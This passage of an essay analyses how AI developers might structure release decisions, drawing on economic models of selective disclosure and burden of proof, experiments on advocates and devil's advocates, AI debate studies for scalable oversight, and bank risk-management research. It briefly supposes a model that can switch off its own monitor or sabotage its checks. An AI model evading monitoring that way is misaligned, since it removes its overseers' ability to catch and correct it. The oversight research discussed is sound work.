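Che and Kartik also found that letting the adviser make the decision can reduce his effort, since he no longer has to persuade anyone. In Aghion and Tirole's earlier model of authority, delegation can increase effort, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Which effect is larger at an AI developer probably depends on whether executives listen to the safety team. A veto may encourage a team whose advice they ignore to investigate more, but it may make a team that can already persuade them less thorough.

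### Three passes out of five

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked in 1986 when parties with a stake in a decision reveal what they know to the decider, assuming that they can hide evidence but not fake it. As Beniers and colleagues explain, the answer depends on how sophisticated the decider is. A sophisticated decider understands what the parties want and draws conclusions from what they leave out. If she knows that a team has five results and it shows her three good ones, she assumes that the other two are bad. A team with four good results therefore shows all four, and even a single biased source reveals a great deal. An unsophisticated decider learns only what someone shows her, so she needs a second party that knows the facts and gains by revealing what the first has hidden.

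Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. A safe model passes each of five tests with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and the results are independent. Merrow's product team runs all five tests, gets three passes and two failures, and shows the decider only the passes.

If she believes the team ran only three tests, she calculates

risk = (0.1 × 0.5³) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.9³) = 1.9%

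*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "naive belief" for an estimate like this, which assumes the sender has disclosed every experiment.

Now suppose she knows that the team ran five tests and always shows three passes if it has them. She has then learned only that the model passed at least three tests, as 50 per cent of unsafe models and 99.1 per cent of safe ones do:

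risk = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.991) = 5.3%

Finally, suppose an opponent reveals the two failures. Exactly three passes out of five occur for 31.25 per cent of unsafe models but only 7.29 per cent of safe ones:

risk = (0.1 × 0.3125) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3125 + 0.9 × 0.0729) = 32%

The 5.3 per cent figure assumes that the team shows three passes even when it has four or five, perhaps because the company's form has room for only three. If teams normally showed every pass, a decider who knew that there were five tests could work out that the other two had failed, and would reach 32 per cent without an opponent. The opponent is therefore most useful when the decider does not know how many tests the team ran. Making product teams register their tests in advance would provide some of the same benefit at much lower cost.

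Suppose Merrow requires at least three passes and blocks the release of any model whose risk appears to be 10 per cent or more. Suppose also that 10 out of 100 models are unsafe.

| What the decider sees | Unsafe models released, out of 10 | Safe models blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes chosen by the product team | 5 | 0.8 |
| All five results | 1.9 | 7.3 |

Full disclosure prevents 3.1 false approvals and adds 6.6 false blocks, so it is worthwhile if a false approval is more than 2.1 times as bad as a false block. A company that sets its limit at 10 per cent already treats a false approval as nine times as bad.

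### What the opponent must be able to see

These benefits depend on the opponent having access to every result. If Merrow's safety team sees only the three passes that the product team hands over, it has no failures to reveal, and the decider's estimate stays at 1.9 or 5.3 per cent.

The decider may even be worse off than if she heard no opposing advocate. Suppose she knows that there were five tests and wrongly believes that the safety team has read all the results. When the team reports no failures, she concludes that the model passed every test and puts the risk at 0.6 per cent. Among models that reach her with three selected passing results, the actual risk is still 5.3 per cent.

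Access is of little use without enough staff. Suppose the safety team can read everything, but has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the hidden results before the deadline. If it reports nothing, the decider should put the risk at 3.6 per cent, not 0.6 per cent. Finding only one of the two failures may not be enough either. If the decider thinks the four results she has seen are the whole record, she puts the risk at 8.7 per cent and releases the model.

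A richer side can also run more tests than its opponent can check. If the product team runs ten tests, even an unsafe model will pass at least three of them 95 per cent of the time. If the team then selects three passes to report, the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 10 per cent before testing to 9.5 per cent. A decider who thinks there were only three tests would put it at 1.9 per cent.

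The imbalance between the teams matters even when neither hides anything. If, in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the product team finds evidence for launching 60 per cent of the time and the safety team finds evidence for stopping 20 per cent of the time, the decider hears only evidence for launching in 48 per cent of cases and only evidence for stopping in 8 per cent. If both teams succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the decider would hear only one side's evidence equally often for each side, in 24 per cent of cases.

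*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) lists similar problems in courts, including differences in the advocates' skill, the greater resources of American prosecutors, and lawyers who keep evidence secret until the trial to catch the other side unprepared. An AI developer could require both teams to exchange evidence a week before the hearing, as courts often do. It could also match the effort spent on the two cases, as Clymer and colleagues proposed for outside experts. Even with equal budgets, the safety team would be at a disadvantage if the product team's engineers built the model and know where to look for evidence.

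### Who loses when nobody has proof

Often neither side can prove its case, so the decider needs a rule, called the burden of proof, for which side then loses. In formal models, the best rule depends on which side would probably have had proof if it were right.

Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe. If a model is safe, the product team can prove it 80 per cent of the time. If a model is unsafe, the safety team can prove it only 30 per cent of the time. When neither offers proof,

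risk = (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28%

The lack of evidence nearly triples the estimated risk, because the product team would probably have had proof if the model were safe. If the two teams swapped their chances of finding proof, the same lack of evidence would lower the estimate to 3.1 per cent. At most developers the product side controls the model and the logs, so it should normally carry the burden of proof, as an applicant for a licence does.

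*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses this idea to compare adversarial procedures, in which the parties present evidence to an arbitrator, with inquisitorial ones, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. It finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. If she assigns the burden of proof well, she can learn more from a party's silence than from her own failure to find evidence. Making one party better informed also helps, because that party finds proof more often and its silence becomes more informative.

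In Shin's model, the parties can withhold evidence but not misreport it. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) allows them to misreport at a cost, and finds that there are then always circumstances in which the arbitrator learns more by investigating alone, which is unbiased but may find nothing, than by hearing the two biased parties. A board committee with its own good technical staff might therefore do better without advocates, particularly if it could not check what they said.

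### Costs and exaggeration

A second team costs money. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the advocates don't duplicate work, because evidence for and against comes from separate searches, but at Merrow both teams would probably have to read the same 600 trial runs. Heavy procedures can also lead the two sides to settle disputes privately. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that long and costly trials lead many parties to accept plea bargains, sometimes against a client's interests. Merrow's teams might likewise agree on a fifty-customer trial to avoid a hearing, and the directors would never learn about the missing logs. Holding hearings only for the most capable models would limit the expense, but the company would need to stop teams from settling those cases themselves.

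Advocates may also exaggerate. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026), sources can misreport the facts, but larger lies hurt them more. A single source that favours release may give the same favourable report about every borderline model, whether slightly safe or slightly unsafe. A rival source with the opposite bias limits this misreporting, but sometimes misreports borderline cases too. In the equilibria that Sanesi and Vaccari select as most plausible, the decider gains from the rival if misreporting hurts the rival enough. She does not gain in every equilibrium, because a very sceptical decider can learn almost everything from one source. A developer that wants the benefit should therefore penalise false statements in the risk case as well as in the safety case, and let each team check the other's figures.

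### A decider who splits the difference

A decider who hears two opposed accounts may settle for something in between. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, model a decider who averages the evidence she sees without allowing for how the advocates chose it. Suppose Merrow rates 100 test runs for danger, and 20 score 9 while 80 score 4. The true average is 5. If the safety team shows her ten of the runs that scored 9 and the product team shows her ten that scored 4, she estimates the average at 6.5.

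Cao and Sun propose dividing the opportunities to present evidence before anyone knows the results. Suppose each team gets fifty runs with the same mix of scores, and any run a team withholds leaves a gap in the presentation. The safety team then shows its ten 9s and the product team shows its forty 4s. The scores shown average 5, so the rare 9s count only in proportion to how often they occur.

The method fails if a team can give an unused place to a more favourable result, because the average then returns to 6.5. Giving each side thirty minutes with the directors has the same flaw, since each team can spend the whole time on its best examples. The directors could instead ask how many runs each team chose its examples from. Averaging also suits some questions better than others. A single run can prove that the model can switch off its own monitor, even if a hundred other runs are uneventful.

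### A decider who favours one side

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the decider makes the best decision the evidence allows, but an executive who has promised investors a launch may not. If he would release any model with a risk below 40 per cent, learning of the two hidden failures would not change his decision, because they raise the risk only to 32 per cent. Sanesi and Vaccari make the related point that better information helps the decider serve her own interests but may leave everyone, taken together, worse off.

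A biased decider also gives the safety advocate less reason to look for evidence. If he ignores half of the sound objections, her prize for winning has to double to keep her looking. A company could double a bonus, but it could hardly double the reputation she gains by winning. If he ignores every objection, no prize will keep her looking.

If the decider is neutral, the same prize offers some protection against capture, as paying a supervisor for proof does. An advocate who already has evidence of danger can expect to gain *K* ÷ *x* by presenting it, or about 3.3*K* if searches succeed 30 per cent of the time, so the product team would have to offer her more than that to stay silent. An adviser on a fixed salary gives up no prize by staying silent, so a smaller favour might be enough to persuade her. The protection disappears if the executives who want the launch also decide whether the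 advocate gets her reward.

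## Experiments on advocates, devil's advocates and single advisers

Researchers have tested the predicted benefits of opposing advocates by assigning people, and more recently AI models, to argue and judge invented disputes. Random assignment avoids the selection of cases that made agencies' win rates hard to interpret. But the tasks are short, nobody's career depends on the outcome, and decision-makers can't punish troublesome advocates. In many experiments, researchers also know the right answer, which AI developers seldom do. The results can therefore show how a role changes what people look for, report and believe, but not how a safety team behaves when its members fear for their jobs.

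### Deciders who arrive with an expectation

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared adversarial trials with inquisitorial ones, in which a neutral person handles the evidence. In their best-known experiment, they tested whether the procedure affects deciders who already lean one way. *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel's review of the book that collected this work, describes the design. Half the participants first read a series of cases in which the act under discussion usually turned out to be unlawful. All participants then heard 50 short facts about a new case, 25 for each side. Some heard every fact from one presenter, while others heard a defence presenter give the facts suggesting the act was lawful and a prosecution presenter give those suggesting it was unlawful.

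Reading the earlier cases led to more guilty verdicts, and this effect was stronger when one person presented everything. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people examine advocates' evidence critically because they expect it to be slanted, but more readily accept what a seemingly balanced presenter tells them.

A board committee that has approved ten launches without an incident will probably expect the eleventh to be safe too. The experiment suggests that two opposed presentations of the same facts would weaken that expectation more than a balanced memo would. However, the facts in the experiment were evenly divided, so neither verdict was correct, and the experiment could not show that two presenters make decisions more accurate. If most models are safe, the committee's expectation is partly justified, and weakening it will lead the committee to block some safe models.

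The presenter who spoke last also had more influence on the verdict, whatever the procedure. A company that held such hearings would need a rule about who speaks last, or would at least need to let both sides reply.

### How hard partisans search

The presenters in that experiment read out facts that the researchers had chosen. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had participants find the facts themselves. They asked 104 first-year law students to investigate whether a man called Adams had acted in self-defence when he stabbed a friend who knocked him to the floor in a tavern fight. Students bought facts with points that they believed were worth money, and each new fact cost more than the one before. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

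Half of the students were partisans, who worked for one side and expected to earn more if it won. The experimenters told the others to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". They also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

When at least half of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought about as many facts as neutral students did. When only a quarter did, partisans bought an average of 26 facts and neutral students about 20. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts that advocates will search where a single investigator would stop, but in this experiment only the advocates with the weaker case did so.

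A safety team arguing against release will often have the weaker case at first, because most early tests of a typical model go well. That would give it a reason to keep testing after a neutral adviser would have stopped. But Diamond and Zeisel point out that each student had only one case, whereas a lawyer with many might neglect a hopeless one to work on those she could win. Similarly, a safety team reviewing five models might neglect the one whose danger was hardest to find.

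The partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while the neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues paired students to work out what a judge would have received from both. The table restates their approximate results as if the dispute were about a release.

| Who presents the evidence | Share of facts presented that favour release, if 25% of those found do | If 50% do | If 75% do |
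|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral teams | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| A product team arguing for release and a neutral safety team | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| A product team arguing for release and a safety team arguing against | 36% | 50% | 64% |

The arrangement with one partisan and one neutral team is closest to what most AI developers do now. In the experiment, it always tilted the evidence towards the partisan. Two opposing partisans removed the tilt when the evidence was even, but when it was uneven, they made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

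If 75 per cent of the facts favour release, those facts make up 88 per cent of what a decider sees with a balanced safety adviser and 64 per cent with two advocates. The distortions are about the same size, but a balanced adviser makes false approvals more likely, while two advocates make false blocks more likely. Lind and colleagues thought the extra searching could correct for an unrepresentative early sample of evidence. Early samples may well be unrepresentative for AI models, since a few hundred trial runs can easily miss a rare failure. If the early sample was accurate, however, the advocates would make a safe model look more dangerous than it is.

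Nobody judged the tavern case, so these figures describe the evidence presented but not its effect on a decision. They also count every fact equally, although a single discovery might decide whether a model is released. Two advocates did not present more facts overall than other pairs, as every kind of pair presented about 18 to 20 different ones.

### Who knows what

Lind's students could all buy facts from the same source at the same price, whereas a safety team may have to ask its opponents for the logs. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) studied this kind of inequality in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. They gave one party a damaging fact and varied what the other party knew. An inquisitorial questioner was better at bringing the fact out when the other party knew nothing about it, but the adversarial procedure was better when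 the other party had a clue.

This matches the formal models, in which an opponent who cannot see the hidden results adds nothing. Merrow's safety team knows what to ask the engineers if it has heard that some runs lack logs. If it has heard nothing, the directors would do better to appoint a neutral investigator with the power to question anyone.

Advocates can also influence the people they question. In two experiments, psychology students watched a film of a fight, and other students playing lawyers then interviewed them. At a mock trial a week later, those interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony in favour of that lawyer's client. Merrow's engineers might also slant their accounts after a long meeting with either team, so the directors should probably read the logs and the engineers' first written accounts as well as each team's summary of them.

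### Whether people accept the procedure

A company has to keep working after a dispute, so it matters whether the losers think they had a fair hearing. Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment in which students played people accused of business espionage and went through either an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial. Both the accused and the observers favoured the adversarial trial. Thibaut and Walker offered students in the United States, England, France and Germany a choice of procedures, and all chose the adversarial one, although France and Germany do not use it.

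Thibaut and Walker also found that participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer worked for the client and not the judge, and when the client chose the lawyer. Each feature increased satisfaction by about the same amount. Observers cared only about having two lawyers. If staff at a developer react similarly, a product team will accept a delay more readily when it has chosen its own spokesperson, while colleagues in other departments may be satisfied knowing only that both sides had a spokesperson.

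In Lind's experiment, the students who acted as lawyers rated partisan opponents as less cooperative, less likeable and more biased than neutral ones. Opposing lawyers can avoid each other after a trial, but Merrow's two teams will need each other's help on the next model.

Diamond and Zeisel object mainly that this research exaggerates the difference between the adversarial and inquisitorial systems. Some of the experimental inquisitors learned about a case only by questioning the parties and stopped when they felt they knew enough, whereas defendants in European courts have lawyers who can ask their own questions. Diamond and Zeisel thought the best procedure might lie between the two. A board committee could combine them by hearing two advocates, questioning both and asking its own specialist to check the disputed facts.

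### What the role does to the advocate

People who argue for one side soon begin to believe it. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class and asked them to predict the result. Within 40 minutes, their predictions were substantially biased towards their own side. Reminding them that a prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy did not reduce the bias.

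*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role also distorts how people interpret evidence. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments relevant to judges, notes that people in such roles may sincerely think they are impartial.

A safety team that has spent a month on a risk case should therefore not also supply the company's official estimate of the risk. As an adviser, Merrow's team put the chance that the log-switching was real at 60 per cent. The same people might just as sincerely say 80 per cent after a month of arguing against the launch. This is also the best experimental reason not to give one team both the duty to oppose a release and the power to veto it. A company could ask staff outside the dispute to make the estimate, or at least collect everyone's estimates before assigning the roles.

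A different problem with balanced advisers is that deciders may misread their careful language. Engel cites work by Martire, Kemp and colleagues in which experts testified that they had found weak evidence for a claim, and the people judging the case tended to treat this as evidence against the claim. An honest adviser who reported "weak evidence" of sabotage could therefore leave a chief executive less worried than if the adviser had written nothing. The adviser might avoid this by giving the estimated risk before and after the new evidence, although Engel also reports that judges handle probabilities badly.

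### Devil's advocates in management experiments

A devil's advocate is someone told to argue against whatever the group favours. A company may have to appoint one if all its managers want to launch a product, whereas courts already have real opponents. The European Commission has panels of officials who do this in competition cases, and from 1587 to 1983 the Catholic Church had an official who argued against each proposed saint.

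Management researchers mostly found that devil's advocacy works. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups analyse a business case using a devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry (debating a plan against a counter-plan) or consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations, and better assumptions behind them, than consensus did. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more fully and were keener to continue working together.

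One explanation is that conflict makes groups use their members' abilities. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either technique produced significantly better recommendations than their members did individually, on average.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of many experiments on this question in a 1990 meta-analysis. He and Valacich later summarized the earlier research in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, which reports that both techniques improved performance compared with relying on an unchallenged expert plan. In their own experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better ones. A product team's safety case is like an unchallenged expert plan when a developer's board reads it with no critique attached, so even a critic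 who is only playing a role looks better than none.

In these experiments, everyone in the group usually received the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that the benefit may therefore come from individuals thinking harder about what they already know. This is an important difference from a release, where people may have different information. At Merrow, one engineer may know that the test environment crashed and another that the monitor depends on the log.

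Greitemeyer and colleagues used a "hidden profile", a task in which a group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. Groups of three chose among three options. In some groups, each member argued for an assigned option, and members swapped options during the discussion so that nobody had to withhold a fact permanently. These groups mentioned more facts than the other groups, both those everyone knew and those only one member knew. Over four tasks they got better at sharing facts that only one member knew, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Evidently, mentioning the facts was not enough to make the group weigh them correctly. A company that introduced risk cases might likewise get fuller documents long before its mistakes declined.

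### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a role-player could replace a person who really disagreed. A first-person account in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes two experiments. In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The options went up in steps of $75,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters secretly scripted the messages that participants received from the other members. In some groups, one of these members argued for a high award as her own view. In others, she made identical arguments because the experimenter had asked her to be a devil's advocate.

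The participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a devil's advocate works better when people know that she believes what she is arguing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants afterwards listed as many solutions as they could. The experimenters compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one who was known to disagree with her assigned position and one who was known to agree with it. All four used the same script. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The devil's advocate who was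 known to believe her own arguments did no better than the other two, although she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue her position.

Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they know she is acting and cannot be persuaded to change her mind. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, says that a devil's advocate has little to gain from pressing hard and often gives up. This cannot explain Nemeth's results, because her scripts had the devil's advocates argue exactly as hard as the sincere dissenters.

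Working adults gave similar results. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option at the start, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they preferred.

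A sincere dissenter can help a group even when she is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, and each member knew only some of the facts about the candidates. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand were more likely to find the best candidate, even when none of them had preferred that candidate at first.

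### Which kind of dissenter is a safety team?

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Schweiger and Schwenk's experiments mainly compared an assigned critic with no critic or an unchallenged plan, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. A devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The experiments also measured different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, which matter when a group is designing safeguards, but a board choosing between release and delay needs to judge evidence correctly.

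A safety team with a duty to argue against release is likely to work like a sincere dissenter but sound to directors like a devil's advocate. Many of its members took the job because they worry about AI. They can spend weeks on a case and, unlike Nemeth's scripted dissenters, present new test results. But everyone knows that the company has told them to object. In Nemeth's second experiment, that knowledge removed the benefit of dissent, even when the critic was known to be sincere.

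This is an argument for the advisory role. If an adviser has recommended nine releases and opposes the tenth, the directors know that she could have approved it and chose not to. An advocate who has opposed all ten gives them no such signal. A developer that uses advocates could recover some of this information by letting the safety team decline to write a risk case when it sees no serious danger, or by asking each member to record separately whether they would personally release the model.

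A formal role may still add something to real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate were less likely to do so. An AI developer with an expensive model and a promised launch date faces a similar temptation. A safety team that doubts the launch and has a formal right to say so combines real disagreement with a formal role.

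Effort may also make an assigned role more sincere. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a share to buy, spend several days writing the case against buying it and then answer questions about it. She considers this close to authentic dissent. Spamann's students began to believe their side in under an hour, so someone who spends a month writing a risk case could well come to believe it. That belief would help the argument but make the author's own estimate of the risk less reliable.

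### Debates between AI models

AI researchers have run similar trials to find ways to help people supervise models that know more than them. In a typical experiment, a judge answers a question about a story they haven't read. In "debate", two models that have read the story argue for different answers. In "consultancy", a single model argues for one answer. The experimenters often choose that answer at random, in which case it is wrong half the time.

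A consultant of this kind is more like a product team that presents its safety case unopposed than like a safety adviser. A result in favour of debate therefore supports giving a partisan an opponent, but it is weaker evidence that two partisans are better than one honest adviser.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges written arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. The judges did about as well without the arguments. A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after longer exchanges between human debaters, compared with 74 per cent after consultancy.

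In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and let judges see which quotations from the story were genuine. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate and 60 per cent with no help, and AI judges reached 76 and 48 per cent. Without verified quotations, a judge would have had to decide which debater to trust. At an AI developer, the equivalent of these quotations is log files that both teams and the directors can open.

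Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried more kinds of question in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker models as judges. Debate was better than consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. It was also better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics problems, the results were mixed. In another version, the models chose which answer to defend, which makes the consultant more like a real adviser. Wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

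This suggests that debate at a developer is most useful to outside directors, who know much less than the two teams. A committee of engineers who had read all the test results might gain little from it.

Later work has used judges with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposed AI models or one. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent compared with a single model. People with mainstream views gained more than sceptics who had started out wrong. Like Thibaut and Walker's experiment, this suggests that opposed advocates weaken a decider's prior belief without removing it, so a chief executive determined to launch could hear a good debate and change his mind only slightly.

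AI debaters also seem to share the overconfidence of human ones. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked models to estimate their chances of winning during a debate. The average estimate rose from about 73 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by the final round, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100. Using one model to write the safety case and another to write the risk case would save a developer a lot of staff time, but the directors should ignore each model's stated confidence and check the evidence it cites.

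## Field studies of reviewers in banks, audits and public agencies

The volunteers in the experiments argued about invented disputes and had little to lose. Researchers have also studied loan officers, pollution auditors and government advisers at work, where their jobs and incomes are at stake. Only one of these studies assigned the reviewers at random. The others either used a law or company rule that sent some cases to a reviewer but not similar ones, or compared organisations that also differed in other ways.

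### A veto over mortgages

The best measurement of a veto comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), which studied about 75,000 home loan applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame when too many loans went bad. Loan officers could approve the safer applications alone, but riskier ones needed a risk manager's approval. This arrangement was a veto because no third person heard both sides and ruled between them, although Berg treats it as a test of Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of opposed advocates.

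The bank's computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), using facts such as income and credit history. It also calculated the loan as a share of the property's value. Until April 2009, only loans worth more than the property needed a risk manager's approval. From May 2009, the bank also required this approval for applicants rated 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value, and for a smaller group rated 8 who wanted to borrow a smaller share. Applicants rated 5 in the 90 to 100 per cent band still needed only the loan officer's approval.

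Borrowers rated 6 are only slightly riskier than those rated 5, so without any review their loans should default slightly more often. They did before the change, but not after it. The table shows the share of loans in that band that defaulted within two years, based on figures from Berg's slides.

| Applicant's rating | Loans before May 2009 | Loans from May 2009 | Did the new rule require a risk manager's approval? |
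|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy was recovering, but they fell more for applicants rated 6 (by about four-fifths) than for those rated 5 (by about half). Berg compared the change in defaults on newly reviewed loans with the change on other loans, and estimated that review cut the odds of default by almost 60 per cent. He also compared loans just above and just below the cut-off after May 2009, and found a reduction of about two-thirds.

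The main threat to this result is that loan officers could influence which side of the cut-off an application fell on. An officer who feared a refusal could adjust the applicant's figures until the rating improved from 6 to 5, then approve the loan himself. If officers did this with their worst applications, defaults would rise among unreviewed loans even if the risk managers' reviews had no effect. The bank's system had kept the figures that officers first entered. When Berg used those instead, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but it was then statistically significant only at the weak 10 per cent level. An AI product team may be similarly tempted if its own test scores determine whether a model needs review. A developer could copy the bank by keeping the first result of every test.

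A fall in defaults doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because a risk manager who refused everyone would have no defaults at all. These risk managers approved about 80 per cent of the applications they reviewed, partly because of an unwritten commitment to accept a certain share. Berg estimated that the loans they refused would have defaulted 15 per cent of the time. This fits an overall default rate of 5 per cent that review halved among the approved loans:

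(0.8 × 2.5%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 5%

A rate of 15 per cent over two years is 7.5 per cent a year, and the loans earned the bank a margin of about 1 per cent. Even if the bank recovered 70 per cent of each bad loan by selling the property, the average refused loan would have lost money. The risk managers probably refused some good loans, but on average the loans they refused were too risky for the bank.

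The risk managers did this without knowing more than the loan officers. They all worked in one city, never spoke to borrowers and relied on documents that the loan officers sent. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed. The loan officer had a financial reason to overlook the repairs. Review had about the same effect whether the loan officer was experienced or not, so Berg credits the risk managers' different incentives. His slides also suggest that the prospect of review made loan officers behave better, as Marino's model of vetoes predicts.

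A bank can tell whether its risk managers are too lenient because it handles thousands of similar loans and learns within a few years which ones failed. An AI developer has far fewer decisions to learn from. Berg's estimate also applies mainly to loans near the cut-off, where the worst outcome was a loss the bank could afford.

### The standing of the chief risk officer

A bank's chief risk officer, who oversees the risks of the whole business, has a job more like that of an AI developer's head of safety. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) used a six-part index to measure the strength of this role at 72 large American banks from 1994 to 2009. Four parts cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.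 The other two cover the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how much a bank's shares fell on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. A score one standard deviation (a measure of how much banks typically differ) higher went with falls that were 11 per cent smaller during the crisis, and 5 to 13 per cent smaller from 1995 to 2010, depending on the method. When the researchers split the index into its parts, the officer's relative pay was mainly linked to higher profits during the crisis, while the quality of the board committee was linked to fewer bad loans and smaller share price falls.

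But strong risk offices may be an effect of caution rather than its cause. Cautious leaders would take fewer risks and also give their risk officer more authority. Their bank's low losses would then come from their caution, and a powerful risk officer at a reckless bank might change nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves found some evidence for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk offices over the next decade, and did not strengthen them any faster than other banks. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* similarly reports weaker risk offices and a greater risk of extreme losses at banks with materialistic chief executives.

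Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out this explanation by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent trait. The link remained, but a bank whose leaders became more cautious could reduce its risks and strengthen its risk office at the same time. They therefore also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk offices after 1998, which the bank's own leaders did not control. The link still held. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, although banks of similar size may have other things in common.

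The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test, because it required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. The 2019 version contained weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk, but the published version found no effect overall.

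The main weakness of this study is that the same law changed many other rules, which may have affected the two groups of banks differently. The study also tested whether a bank had a risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured how important the officer was. A bank that resented the requirement could have appointed someone its traders ignored.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, that risk did not fall at banks that the law forced to create a risk committee. Banks that had chosen to create one earlier had lower risk on some measures, especially if the committee's members had more expertise in risk. In interviews, the researchers found that committees questioned managers seriously, but that tasks required by regulators limited their time for this.

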